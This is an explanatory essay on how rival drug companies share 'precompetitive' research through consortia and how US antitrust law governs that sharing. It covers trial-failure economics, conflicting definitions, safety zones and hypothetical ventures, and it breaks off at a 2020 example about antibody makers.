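# How pharmaceutical consortia drew and policed the precompetitive boundary

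## Why rival drug companies share some research and guard the rest

Pharmaceutical companies compete to invent, patent and sell drugs, but since the late 1990s many have also done some of their research together. They call this research "precompetitive", meaning that rivals may do it jointly because sharing it gives none of them an advantage. The term comes from the industry and has no settled legal definition. Most of the joint work takes place in consortia, which are standing research bodies of several companies that often include regulators, universities or charities. *Pre-Competition* (Contreras and Vertinsky, 2016) cites a survey that counted fifty significant collaborations of this kind in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals by 2010.

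The members of a consortium agree on a boundary between what they share and what each firm keeps private. They share things such as maps of human genetic variation or better tests for kidney damage. Each firm keeps its own compounds (the chemical or biological substances it is testing as possible drugs) and its pipeline (the drugs it has in development, with their order and timing). The boundary should depend on what a competitor could do with the data, which changes as a drug moves from the laboratory to the pharmacy.

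### One drug, stage by stage

Work on a drug usually starts with a target, a molecule, most often a protein, that seems to play a part in a disease and that a drug might block or activate. University laboratories publish much of the science about targets, but they cannot publish which ones a particular company has picked, or has tried and given up. A competitor who knew that could copy the good choices and skip the bad ones.

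Chemists then look for a compound that acts on the target. According to *Step 1* of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guide to drug development, thousands of compounds may be candidates at this point, but only a few still look promising after early tests. In *From Lab Bench to Bedside* (2014), Pew Charitable Trusts puts the losses at 5,000 to 10,000 compounds for every drug approved. The structure of a surviving compound is among a drug company's most closely guarded secrets, because another firm's chemists can use it to design similar compounds. In *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) linked drug candidates to the molecularly similar drugs that companies developed after them, and found that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successes. A rival that saw a new structure early could start building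 on it sooner, perhaps before the owner had its patents in place.

Before testing the compound in people, the company tests it in cells and animals. According to Biotility, a University of Florida programme, these studies are usually small but must provide detailed information on doses and toxicity. A finding that a certain chemical group injures the kidney would help every chemist in the industry. But if the company also named the compound, a competitor would learn that a particular project was in trouble.

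To begin trials in people, the company sends the FDA its animal data, manufacturing information, study plans and any earlier results in humans, and the agency has 30 days to review them. For a competitor, that file would be close to a complete copy of the project. FDA's *Step 3* gives rough numbers for the three phases of trials that follow. Phase 1 tests what dose the body tolerates, in 20 to 100 people, and about 70% of drugs move on. Phase 2 tests the drug in up to several hundred patients, which gives more evidence on safety and helps the company plan the larger trials, and about a third of drugs move on. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients to find out whether the drug works, and 25 to 30% move on. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. The Merck Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet* gives typical durations of 2 to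 6.5 years for laboratory and animal work and another seven years for the trials.

After phase 3 the FDA examines all the data and decides whether to approve the drug, then monitors its safety once it is on sale. By this stage the drug's structure is public, and the owner relies on patents to protect it. A rival would still like to see commercial information, such as production costs, planned prices, launch dates and the design of the next version.

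### What a rival learns from a failed trial

Economists have measured what information is worth at the trial stage. Competitors have long been able to find out that a trial existed, but *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2024) points out that they lacked comprehensive information about its design and outcome before a 2007 US disclosure law.

When a rival's drug fails, a company has one less competitor but may also have reason to doubt its own drug. In an invented example, a drug has a 30% chance of success, success would be worth $1 billion, and the remaining trials cost $250 million. The average return is $300 million, more than the trials cost, so the company carries on. Then a rival drug for the same disease, working by the same mechanism, fails in its trial. Success would now be worth more, say $1.5 billion, because there would be one fewer seller. But the mechanism now looks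 doubtful, and the chance of success drops to 15%. The average return falls to $225 million, less than the trials cost, so the company would do better to stop.

In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) tested which of the two effects is stronger in practice. Using data on the whole industry's clinical projects from 1997 to 2014, he compared how often companies dropped phase 2 projects with and without news of a competitor's failure. When the failed drug shared both the disease and the technology, companies more than doubled their rate of quitting. When it shared only the technology, the rate rose by 18%. A failure in the same disease with a different technology made no difference on average. The result held up in several checks for the possibility that similar projects had failed independently for the same reason. He estimates that without such learning companies would have run about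 3.7% more quarters of phase 2 trials, at a cost of over two billion dollars.

News of failure saves competitors money, so a firm has little reason to share it. Consistent with this, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that before 2017, companies reported 85% of successful phase 2 trials but only 60% of unsuccessful ones. A stricter federal rule then raised the figures to 92% and 75%.

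The same study also offers a reasonable argument for secrecy. After the rule took effect, the median phase 2 trial took about 900 days to complete, up from about 700, and companies were slower to follow a phase 1 trial with another. Cunningham and colleagues favour the explanation that firms have a reason to wait when they expect to see their rivals' results for free. A comparison of before and after cannot prove this, since costs or trial methods may have changed at the same time. But the researchers also found that companies were less likely to start a phase 2 trial when many related trials had finished and not yet reported, and that this was true only from 2017 on. If they are right, sharing everything would leave fewer firms willing to go first.

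### Why companies began to share

The rising cost of developing drugs was the main pressure on companies to share research. The number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of research spending roughly halved every nine years between 1950 and 2010, according to an analysis that Contreras and Vertinsky cite. Yildirim, Gottwald and colleagues (2016), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Drug Development*, quote estimates for single companies from 1997 to 2011, which divide all research spending, including spending on failures, by the number of drugs that reached the market. The estimate is $3.7 billion per drug for Amgen and $11.8 billion for AstraZeneca. These figures are rough, since AstraZeneca had only five new drugs in the period and a sixth would have cut its average by about $2 billion. Approvals also picked up after 2010, though many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases.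 Still, the decline over sixty years was clear enough to worry every large firm.

Much of the money went on drugs that failed late, and companies were particularly interested in failures from toxicity. Goldman, Compton and Mittleman (2013), in *Public-private partnerships as driving forces in the quest for innovative medicines*, call the prediction of side effects a major area of precompetitive research and a concern that patients, industry and regulators share. All three ran partnership programmes at the time, so they had a cause to promote. Late failures are also more often due to drugs not working well enough than to toxicity. In a Fortune (2019) count of 420 phase 3 trials that companies stopped between 2008 and 2017, 27% failed for that reason, more than twice the share that failed because of side effects, though the writer warned that the categories were murky.

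Sharing probably developed around safety because a better safety test is easy to share. Whether a drug works depends on its owner's choice of target and compound, but a test that detects kidney damage early is useful to every company, whatever it is developing. The test is more useful if a regulator accepts it, which is easier to arrange when many firms present the evidence together.

Some problems were too big for one firm. Between 1976 and 2007, according to Contreras and Vertinsky, 28 drugs left the US market for safety reasons, some of them because of reactions that trials had not fully revealed. Such reactions may depend on a patient's genes. No single company had enough patients to find the genetic pattern, because the cases are rare and scattered around the world, doctors often misdiagnose them, and several chemically related drugs from different makers can cause the same reaction.

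Companies also shared research to protect themselves. If someone else patented basic facts about the genome, every drug maker might have to pay to use them. Publishing first could keep those facts free for everyone.

### Six consortia

The consortia the companies later founded reflect each of these motives. The SNP Consortium, which began in 1999, was one of the earliest. Ten large drug companies, some technology firms and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for a public map of the single-letter differences in human DNA (single nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs), largely to prevent anyone from patenting them.

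The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, which dates from 2006, belongs to the Critical Path Institute, a non-profit that supports an FDA programme to modernise drug development. The consortium's members look for better ways to detect early that a drug is harming an organ, typically using a biomarker, a measurable sign in the body such as a protein in urine. The international Serious Adverse Events Consortium started in 2007, backed by six drug companies, to find the genetic variants behind rare and dangerous drug reactions. Contreras was legal counsel to both this consortium and the SNP Consortium, so he writes about them as an insider.

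Europe's Innovative Medicines Initiative is much larger and is an umbrella for many separate consortia. The European Union and the European drug industry's federation launched it in 2008 to make drug research more efficient. Its first phase had a budget of €2 billion and about 60 projects. TransCelerate, which large drug companies set up in 2012, works on the practical side of running clinical trials, for instance through common templates for trial plans.

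The Accelerating Medicines Partnership came closest to the research companies normally compete over. In 2014 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the FDA, ten companies and several patient groups and foundations agreed to search together for drug targets in Alzheimer's disease, type 2 diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis and lupus. The NIH contributed $121.5 million over five years and the companies $110.6 million. Companies had until then picked targets in secret, and the partners negotiated for more than two years before reaching an agreement.

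### Why the law takes an interest before there is a product

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids agreements between firms that unreasonably restrict competition. The textbook case is a price-fixing cartel, but companies with nothing yet to sell can also make unlawful agreements.

But companies also compete to invent drugs, and an agreement can damage that competition years before the first sale. Suppose that only two firms are developing a drug for some disease, and they agree that one of them will stop. Prices do not change, because neither firm has a drug to sell yet, but patients lose one of two independent attempts, possibly the one that would have worked. The remaining firm has less reason to hurry, and if its drug reaches the market, no rival will hold the price down. US authorities use the term "research and development market" for this competition to invent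 products that do not yet exist.

Joint research can do similar harm even when no one intends it, because companies that pool their work tend to pursue fewer separate lines of inquiry. Contreras and Vertinsky point to two situations that US agencies singled out in guidelines of 2000: joint research that might make a member's existing product obsolete, and research in fields where regulatory approval stops latecomers from catching up. Drug development fits the second description, since a newcomer would need nine years or more. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in late 2024, but the economic reasoning does not depend on them. The agencies also wrote that most joint research agreements help competition, because partners can split costs, combine skills and attempt things that none could manage alone.

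The other worry is that people working together may share competitively sensitive information, which is any non-public fact, such as a price, a cost or a product plan, that would help rivals predict or align their conduct. If a scientist at a meeting about liver toxicity mentions that her company has delayed its phase 3 trial by two years, a competitor with a similar drug learns that it can take its time. That weakens competition even though nobody has made a deal.

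The agencies worried more about disclosures of current information than of old information, and more about one company's figures than about figures that combined several companies. A consortium may therefore be able to safely circulate an average, or a result from a project its owner dropped long ago, but not a member's plans for next year.

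## What "precompetitive" means and why the definitions conflict

Drug companies often treat the word "precompetitive" as if it gave their joint research some protection from competition law. In 2016, Contreras and Vertinsky found no such protection in the United States. They searched antitrust statutes, regulations, agency guidance, court judgments and government settlements, and as far as they could determine, nobody had defined the term or tried to. No court or antitrust agency had declared precompetitive work exempt.

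Organisers have still relied on the word "precompetitive" to address legal concerns. The SNP Consortium filed notices with the antitrust authorities and made rules for its members, but it also used the precompetitive nature of its genetic map to ease those concerns. When the Accelerating Medicines Partnership (AMP) began, the NIH said the partnership should raise no antitrust concerns because the research was early and precompetitive and the partners would publish all the results.

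### Four ways to define the word

Contreras and Vertinsky surveyed how people in industry and government used the term by searching industry publications and federal policy papers and taking part in conferences and workshops on existing collaborations. The survey was informal and gave no counts, so it is better evidence of the range of meanings than of how common each one is. Most definitions described companies and other interested parties working together to produce something of use to the whole industry. They differed on what makes the work suitable for sharing: its stage, the kind of data, the publication of the results or the people taking part.

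In 2010 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, defined precompetitive work by stage of research. Its definition covers laboratory and animal research on drug targets, plus "the early stages of clinical testing". This is easy to apply because everyone in the industry knows which stage a project has reached, but the stage is a poor guide to what a rival could learn. A company chooses its target at the very start, and that choice is one of its best-kept secrets. By contrast, the Serious Adverse Events Consortium studies reactions to drugs already on sale, and its members still call the work precompetitive.

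Some definitions are based on the kind of data or tool being shared. The Pistoia Alliance, a life-science industry group, describes its work as sharing data that are essential to innovation "but provide little competitive advantage". In a 2010 presentation, Chris Waller more strictly limited the term to standards, data or processes that are common across an industry and give no advantage over peers.

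These definitions come closer to the reason for having a boundary, but "advantage" is ambiguous. A company that shares its secret list of promising targets gives up an advantage, yet once every rival has the list, nobody is ahead. If the only test were whether anyone is ahead after sharing, companies could call anything precompetitive as long as they all received it at the same time. To exclude anything, the definition must also account for what the owner gives up.

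Officials at the NIH and the FDA put more weight on publication. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, described AMP as precompetitive partly because the partners would share their findings openly. Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's centre for drug evaluation, wrote that companies guard commercial findings, while precompetitive results are meant for publication and scientific scrutiny. She added that the research should improve the tools and techniques of drug development rather than develop a specific product.

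Contreras and Vertinsky think this emphasis probably comes from the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read human DNA, whose laboratories had to release new sequence data within 24 hours. Publication protects outsiders by letting them use the results without joining. But it does not remove every danger to competition, because two companies that publicly announced their future launch dates would still be informing each other.

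**Who takes part.** Woodcock also described precompetitive research as science done together by people who ordinarily compete commercially. Many of these collaborations include a university or a government agency, which influences how people see them. But a public partner is weak evidence that the work is precompetitive. Yildirim and colleagues, for example, describe a commercial alliance between Bayer and the German Cancer Research Center, which is funded mainly by the government. The two were jointly funding about 15 projects. Bayer has an option to license the results and turn them into products, and the centre receives a share of the revenue.

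### The same four items under each definition

To see how the definitions differ, suppose several rival companies and a university work together on each item below and publish everything.

| Item | By stage | By kind of data | By public release | By who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of human genetic variation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toxicity results for an abandoned compound | Yes | Depends on the detail | Yes | Yes |
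| List of validated drug targets | Yes | No, if a member already had it | Yes | Yes |
| Mid-stage trial of a new drug | Unclear | No | Yes for Collins, no for Woodcock | Yes |

All four definitions cover the genome map. That may be one reason why it was among the first things the companies shared.

The toxicity results come from animal studies, so they count as early research. Whether they give a rival an advantage depends on how much the owner reveals. Reporting only the dose, the organ and the general chemical class helps everyone design safer drugs, but adding the full structure also shows rivals chemistry that the company may have spent years developing. An abandoned compound can also still be valuable to its owner. Goldman and colleagues report that companies used new tests for kidney damage to reassess promising compounds they had dropped. Even so, twelve companies pooled results from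 animal toxicity studies with several public partners in eTOX, a project of the Innovative Medicines Initiative.

The definitions conflict most clearly over the list of validated targets, which are targets that researchers have good evidence they can act on to change the disease. Research on targets is central to the Institute of Medicine's definition, but choosing targets is also one of the main ways drug companies compete. The case for calling AMP precompetitive is that its partners start with data containing so many possible targets that nobody knows which to try first. On this view, no company gives up an advantage, because the valuable list does not exist until the partners produce it together. That argument is reasonable at the start of a project, but it weakens as the list gets shorter, and it does not apply to a company that already has good targets of its own.

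Even the definition by stage doesn't settle whether the mid-stage trial is precompetitive. "Early stages of clinical testing" certainly includes phase 1, but it may or may not include phase 2. The result is valuable to competitors, as Krieger's study of failed trials showed. The trial would qualify under Collins's emphasis on open results, but Woodcock would exclude it if a company meant to sell the drug. A proposed partnership called Arch2POCM would have treated everything through phase 2 as precompetitive, but few large companies supported it.

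The answers in the last two columns of the table are almost all "yes" because the example assumed joint work and full publication. If the same companies kept the results to themselves, every answer under public release would become "no", although the research would be the same. The organisers decide who can join and whether to publish. Those decisions matter a great deal to outsiders, but they are weak evidence of whether the information itself is sensitive.

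### A boundary that companies choose

Some people in the industry accept that the boundary is a choice rather than a fact about the research. Contreras and Vertinsky quote several experts who see consortia as a chance to "redefine the precompetitive space". They also cite a Pfizer executive who thought that basic biology, the understanding of disease and even responses to drugs could be precompetitive, and that areas Pfizer treated as competitive might become precompetitive later. Goldman and colleagues define precompetitive research as falling outside the field where drug companies have traditionally competed, so their definition depends on industry habits that can change.

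Goldman and colleagues, for example, describe late-stage antibiotic trials, the last ones before a company applies for approval, as part of an extended precompetitive space, explaining that companies needed incentives to work in this area. A late-stage trial of a profitable cancer drug would involve much the same kind of research, but because the market is different, the drug's owner would be unlikely to call the trial precompetitive.

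Companies have even shared their own compounds under this label. *Donated chemical probes for open science* (Müller, Ackloo and colleagues, 2018) describes an agreement by seven drug companies to each release ten compounds from their research pipelines, along with the supporting data. The compounds serve as chemical probes, small molecules that act on one particular protein and help researchers find out what it does. Producing one good probe takes one to two years and about €2 million, so Müller and colleagues value the 70 compounds at €140 million or more. At least one of the compounds had already been in clinical trials for cancer.

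Müller and colleagues call this a precompetitive collaboration, although Waller's definition would exclude information such as the structure of a company's own compound. However, each company chose which compounds to donate and considered its intellectual property when choosing, so the companies may have given up little that they still hoped to sell. The donations are good evidence that companies can share data about a single compound, but they do not show that companies will share compounds that still matter to their business.

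Earlier choices about what to share also affect later ones. Once everyone has the same genome map, companies compete over what they can do with it rather than over the map itself. This changes what a company sees as its advantage, and so what it thinks it can share without losing that advantage.

### When one company's tool is another's product

The companies that choose the boundary are mostly drug companies, and they do not bear all the consequences. Some definitions distinguish "enabling" tools, which many companies can use in their research, from the products that result. Contreras and Vertinsky point out that the companies that make these tools often compete intensely to sell them.

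Biomarkers illustrate the problem. Drug companies can test their drugs by measuring a protein that reveals kidney damage, and they usually want that test to be cheap and free of patents. Diagnostics companies sell such tests, and patents on them may be central to their business. If ten drug companies jointly discover the biomarker and publish it, they lower their own costs but may take away something a diagnostics company hoped to sell. Patients may gain from a cheaper test, or lose if diagnostics companies have less reason to develop better ones.

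A consortium can also produce something that is both a research tool and a product. Goldman and colleagues mention Imidia, a European project that created a line of human insulin-producing cells for diabetes research. Three drug companies used the cells as a tool in developing their medicines, while a small firm developed them as a product to sell.

### Vertinsky's case that the idea is a myth

Vertinsky (2015), in *Patents, Partnerships, and the Pre-Competitive Collaboration Myth in Pharmaceutical Innovation*, supports partnerships between companies and public bodies but objects to the belief that some area of research is free of competition. Drug companies can largely decide what counts as precompetitive, because few partnerships would succeed without them. They may favour open access to what they buy while keeping patents on what they sell. She also suggests that large companies could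 give up patents selectively to make it harder for start-ups to enter the industry.

Vertinsky argues that competition continues inside the partnership too. A company that believes it is ahead in the search for a target has little reason to join, and a member that gets ahead later has a reason to share less or leave. AMP requires its members to publish a discovery before they use it in their own drug programmes, but Vertinsky points out that it was unclear how they would decide when to publish and return to competition. Each company would prefer to do so while it was in the lead, and one with a possible advantage might delay the work until the agreement ended.

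Her other main objection is that precompetitive partnerships concentrate on areas where sharing already happens and neglect those where it is badly needed. Her example is the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, which began in 2004 to find biomarkers that track the disease. The NIH provided two-thirds of its original money, and companies and foundations provided the rest. Academic researchers follow patients over time, and qualified scientists anywhere can obtain the images and test results. By 2013 more than 4,000 scientists had received data, which had led to over 700 papers. But the data come only from the initiative's own studies and exclude drug companies' private trials, including failed ones that might save others from repeating a mistake.

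This is a fair criticism of the project's scope, but the example also counts against her claim that such partnerships lead to little extra sharing. Vertinsky reports that no single company wanted to pay for the project, although all the major ones were happy to take part. Companies that are willing to share something may never do so because nobody will organise and fund the work. A partnership that solves this problem is useful even if its members give up no secrets.

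Her argument about competition inside partnerships is harder to answer. It concerns companies' incentives, so it does not prove that companies in AMP withheld discoveries. But calling the project precompetitive does not remove those incentives. She wants governments to support cooperation in areas where companies openly compete, and proposes a limited exception to patent rights for collaborative drug research.

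### What vagueness costs and what it allows

Contreras and Vertinsky warn that relying on the word may lead companies to feel safe in an early collaboration that harms competition, or to avoid a later one that would help it. If the only three companies studying a rare disease merged their early research and published all the results, they would satisfy the definitions by stage, by release and by participants, but would reduce three lines of research to one. Pooling what companies learned from old, failed phase 3 trials sounds competitive because the trials came late, yet it could spare future patients from joining trials with little chance of success.

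It is difficult to tell how often the label has misled anyone. The SNP Consortium and the Serious Adverse Events Consortium used the word but also took legal precautions, so the label did not make them careless. AMP is harder for outsiders to judge because its detailed agreements are confidential.

Vagueness also lets companies agree that some research is worth doing together before they agree on every item they will share. They can begin with a modest project and extend it as they gain experience. In the early drug consortia, "precompetitive" referred mainly to data about the human genome. If the companies had fixed that meaning in 1999, they might have excluded the later work on drug reactions, targets and chemical probes, or at least had to argue about the definition before starting it.

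That advantage is greatest while companies are still discussing whether to cooperate. Once the work begins, "precompetitive" is too vague to help a scientist decide whether she may name a compound or mention a delayed trial. It is also too vague to help a lawyer judge whether the project is lawful. Contreras and Vertinsky propose that companies and agencies examine the likely benefits and harms to competition of each collaboration, whatever its stage.

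## What US competition law lets rivals share

A drug consortium faces the same antitrust test as any other agreement between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts condemn only agreements that restrict competition unreasonably. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the rule. Private parties can also sue and, if they win, normally collect three times their losses.

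A violation requires an agreement, so a company does nothing unlawful if it reads that a rival's trial has failed and drops its own similar project.

### Two ways to judge an agreement

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means they condemn such agreements without studying the industry or considering justifications. The usual examples are agreements to fix prices, cut output or divide up markets. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. According to Contreras and Vertinsky, courts will almost certainly apply the rule of reason to a drug research consortium unless it is a front for a cartel.

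Under the rule of reason, a court or agency considers how free the members remain to do their own research, what information they exchange and how long the arrangement lasts. The agencies have tended to treat a collaboration of more than ten years as a merger. They also ask whether the members have market power, which is enough weight in a market to distort competition. Evidence that the members meant to suppress competition counts against them, but good intentions do not excuse a harmful agreement.

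Benefits count only if they reach consumers through the market, for example as lower prices, better products or faster development. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a poll on whether AI companies need an exemption to cooperate on safety, one antitrust expert says that case arguably stops agencies from weighing other kinds of benefits against lost competition.

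This should not trouble a consortium that develops a better test for liver damage, because the test helps its members make better drugs sooner. But if the same companies agreed to stop developing a class of drugs they all thought too dangerous, the agreement would be much harder to defend, even if they were right about the danger.

### What the courts decided about shared information

The Supreme Court worked out much of the law on information exchange in cases about flooring, cement and cardboard boxes. A note by the US delegation to the OECD's *Roundtable on Information Exchanges Between Competitors Under Competition Law* (2010) summarises these cases.

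In 1921 the Supreme Court ruled against hardwood producers who had been sending one another daily, weekly and monthly reports on the smallest details of their business while prices rose steeply. In 1925 it ruled in favour of maple flooring makers who had also pooled figures. Their figures were combined, covered only past sales and were open to nearly all their customers, and their prices had not become uniform.

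In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard shipping boxes that had exchanged price information, although they had no agreement on what to charge. On request, one firm would tell another the latest price it had charged or quoted. There were few sellers, their boxes were much alike, and customers could not easily buy less when prices rose, so the Court concluded that even these irregular exchanges had weakened competition. In 1978 it held that exchanging prices is not illegal per se, and that the structure of the industry and the nature of the information both matter.

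None of these cases involved research, but they help explain why the agencies worried more about a member's current plans than about old, combined figures. The box makers' case also suggests that exchanging such plans is most dangerous when only three or four firms are working on a disease.

### The cooperative research statute

In the early 1980s, when Americans were worried about Japanese competition, companies complained that the fear of antitrust suits was discouraging joint research. Congress responded in 1984 with the law now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to the setting of technical standards in 2004.

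The Act applies to joint ventures, which it defines broadly enough to include experiments, testing, exchanging and analyzing research information, and running shared laboratories. A venture can keep its work confidential, apply for patents and license the results. Contreras and Vertinsky think most precompetitive drug collaborations would qualify.

The definition excludes exchanges of information on costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution unless the venture reasonably needs them for its purpose. Members of a consortium that runs a joint trial could therefore discuss the trial's cost, since they have to share the bill, but would have no such reason to discuss what each plans to charge for a drug. The same condition applies to dividing up markets and to restricting a member's other research or the inventions it makes outside the venture.

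If a venture meets the definition, courts must judge it under the rule of reason, even if a plaintiff says it belongs to a type they condemn per se. They must examine its actual effects on competition, including competition in research.

To limit the damages it might have to pay, the venture must also notify the Attorney General and the FTC within 90 days of its members signing a written agreement. Any member may do this on behalf of the others. The notice names the members and describes the nature and objectives of the work, and the government then publishes a summary. If the membership changes, the venture has 90 days to report it.

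After that, anyone who successfully sues over conduct the notice covers can recover only actual losses and legal fees. If a court found that a consortium had cost a competitor $30 million, the consortium would owe that amount plus fees, instead of the $90 million plus fees an ordinary defendant would owe. The government can still sue, and a court can still order the members to end the venture.

The protection is therefore limited, but it has few drawbacks. The main one is publicity, since every competitor can learn from the notice that these companies are working together in this field. That hardly matters to a consortium that intends to announce itself and publish its results anyway. The SNP Consortium and the Serious Adverse Events Consortium both filed notices under this Act.

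### Numbers that companies could plan around

Under the rule of reason, a company's lawyers cannot be sure in advance whether an arrangement is lawful. The agencies tried to reduce this uncertainty by publishing "safety zones", conditions under which they would not challenge an arrangement except in extraordinary circumstances.

One set came from policy statements on health care that the two agencies issued in 1996. They were meant for hospitals and doctors taking part in surveys of prices or pay. A third party had to manage the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old, which ruled out future prices. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, none accounting for more than 25% of it, and readers had to be unable to work out what any one provider charged.

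A consortium could adapt these conditions to other sensitive data, although the agencies did not have drug research in mind. Suppose seven companies wanted to know how often a certain type of compound causes liver damage. They could each send old results to an outside statistician, who would publish only the overall rate. If one company had supplied most of the compounds, the rate would reveal a good deal about that company's research, which the 25% limit was meant to prevent.

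Sharing data through a third party does not by itself make the exchange lawful. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026), a law firm's survey of recent cases, describes a suit in which Pepsi and other food companies allege that sugar refiners exchanged non-public price and supply data through a market analyst. In September 2026 the Justice Department settled with Agri Stats, a company that compiles data from competing meat producers. Katerberg and Ortega Alvarez (2026), in *DOJ-Agri Stats Settlement Offers Key Benchmarking Lessons*, treat the settlement as new guidance for companies that want to compare their performance with rivals'.

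The other safety zones came from the agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors. The agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration if it and its members together held no more than 20% of each market it might affect. Research may have no sales to measure, so the zone for research instead required at least three other independent research efforts with the necessary assets and the incentive to do closely similar work. The agencies' separate guidelines on licensing patents and other intellectual property required four, and lawyers sometimes confuse the two. Neither of the 2000 zones applied to agreements that were illegal per se, and a collaboration outside the zones was not presumed unlawful.

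The 20% test depended heavily on how one defined the market. Contreras and Vertinsky imagine two companies that together sell 55% of the treatments for a new strain of influenza. They want to develop a version for children, but a third company has the only approved one and refuses to license its patents. The partners have no sales in the market for children's treatments, so the agencies would be unlikely to object, even though the companies already sell products and nobody would call their work precompetitive.

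These tests were less useful for most large drug consortia. Contreras and Vertinsky point out that a consortium often includes most of the firms that could pursue a particular treatment, which leaves too few outside it to meet the tests.

### Withdrawal and the 2026 inquiry

Companies can no longer rely on either set of safety zones. The agencies withdrew the health care statements in 2023 and the collaboration guidelines in December 2024. They said the collaboration guidelines no longer reflected later court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the FTC and now its chairman, dissented.

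The withdrawals did not change the Sherman Act, the court decisions or the cooperative research statute. The guidelines had never bound the courts, but companies could use them to predict how the government would probably use its discretion. Without them, the agencies decide case by case and companies have to do their own analysis, as the National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Launch Inquiry into Updating Antitrust Guidance for Business Collaborations* (2026) explains.

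On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance*, they asked which topics and technologies, such as joint licensing, algorithmic pricing and data sharing, most needed guidance, and set an April 24 deadline for comments. The announcement described replacing the old guidelines as "key to promoting certainty". Ferguson blamed the previous administration for leaving "millions of businesses in the dark".

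In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) said the agencies were still updating the guidelines. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who had helped launch the inquiry, had left at the end of June, and by late November the Senate had not confirmed a permanent successor. The agencies do not appear to have issued replacement guidelines by then. Most of the experts in the Chamber's November poll on AI opposed a new exemption, but several wanted guidance or quick answers for companies that ask about a specific plan.

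### Competition to invent gene therapies

Counting rival research efforts only makes sense if research can be a market of its own. The agencies applied that idea to drugs when the Swiss companies Ciba-Geigy and Sandoz decided to merge and form Novartis in 1996.

Both companies held patents that were critical to gene therapy, which treats disease by altering or adding genes in a patient's cells. The FDA had not approved any gene therapy, so there were no sales, prices or market shares to examine, but the two companies had been competing to develop one. The FTC feared that Novartis, with both sets of patents, might refuse to license them and so prevent other researchers from continuing their work.

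Under a settlement, Novartis agreed to license its gene therapy patents to Rhône-Poulenc, a leading competitor, and the merger went ahead. The remedy kept at least one strong rival competing in gene therapy, although it could not restore the competition between Ciba-Geigy and Sandoz.

This case involved a merger, whereas a consortium is usually a much looser arrangement whose members remain independent. Still, the case shows that patents may matter more than the number of firms, because a firm that cannot get a licence cannot compete effectively.

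Research markets are difficult to define. In the gene therapy case, the agency could identify the important patents and their owners, but in a field at an earlier stage, where a successful treatment might come from an unexpected branch of biology, it would be hard to list the rivals. Contreras and Vertinsky acknowledge that antitrust officials disagree about how far the law should intervene.

### Two ventures compared

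Contreras and Vertinsky test the rules on several hypothetical collaborations. Two involve drugs that do not exist yet, and in both, the participating companies dominate research on the disease.

| | Parkinson's venture | Lung cancer venture |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Six drug companies | Three biotechnology companies |
| Share of research spending | Over 90% of private US spending | 75% of industry spending |
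| Joint work | New studies and trials to find biomarkers that track the disease | Pooling data from members' failed trials, then choosing the most promising approach |
| Results | Free to the public | Members only |
| Outsiders | Can use everything published | Two smaller rivals, both excluded |
| Organisation | Separate body under joint control | No separate body |
| Length | Ten years | Not stated |

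The Parkinson's venture looks worse on market share alone. It includes nearly every company that spends money on the disease, and each was looking for biomarkers independently before the venture began. Contreras and Vertinsky expect the members to cut back their own research and conclude that the venture creates a significant risk to competition. If the members also hold the main patents on Parkinson's treatments, newcomers may be unable to replace the lost competition.

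However, there is a good case for the venture's benefits. A biomarker that shows whether Parkinson's disease is getting worse would help every company test its drugs, and each member would still develop its own drugs. The members produce new knowledge that might take any one of them much longer to obtain alone, and companies outside the venture get the results free. Contreras and Vertinsky think the venture may pass scrutiny under competition law but are not certain. They suggest that the members offer outsiders licences to any patents that would block Parkinson's research.

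A shorter agreement would probably also help. Ten years is the limit beyond which the agencies have treated collaborations as mergers, and many of the real consortia organised their work in projects of five years or less.

In the lung cancer venture, the companies are trying to reduce the number of approaches. That saves them money, but Contreras and Vertinsky explain that private savings do not justify an agreement that otherwise harms competition. The two smaller companies also fall further behind because they lack the data the three leaders now share. Because no separate organisation keeps the joint work apart from the members' own projects, scientists designing a company's next drug may learn about its rivals' plans.

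Sharing data from failed trials could save patients from joining similar ones, which counts in the venture's favor. But a court would ask whether the companies could get this benefit with fewer restrictions. They could publish the data, or at least offer them to the two smaller companies. That would still spare patients the repeated failures, and all five companies would decide independently what to try next.

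So the Parkinson's venture is more likely to pass, despite its larger share of the research. But this assumes that six companies would keep developing separate drugs after ten years of working together, and a court would want evidence of that.

### What six antibody makers could tell one another

Companies that want more certainty about a real plan can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The answer depends on the facts the companies provide and does not prevent a private lawsuit.

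Six companies used this procedure in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Eli Lilly, AbCellera, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech and GlaxoSmithKline were all developing monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that can bind to a virus. They expected no single company could make enough of a successful treatment and wanted to prepare before regulators approved one.

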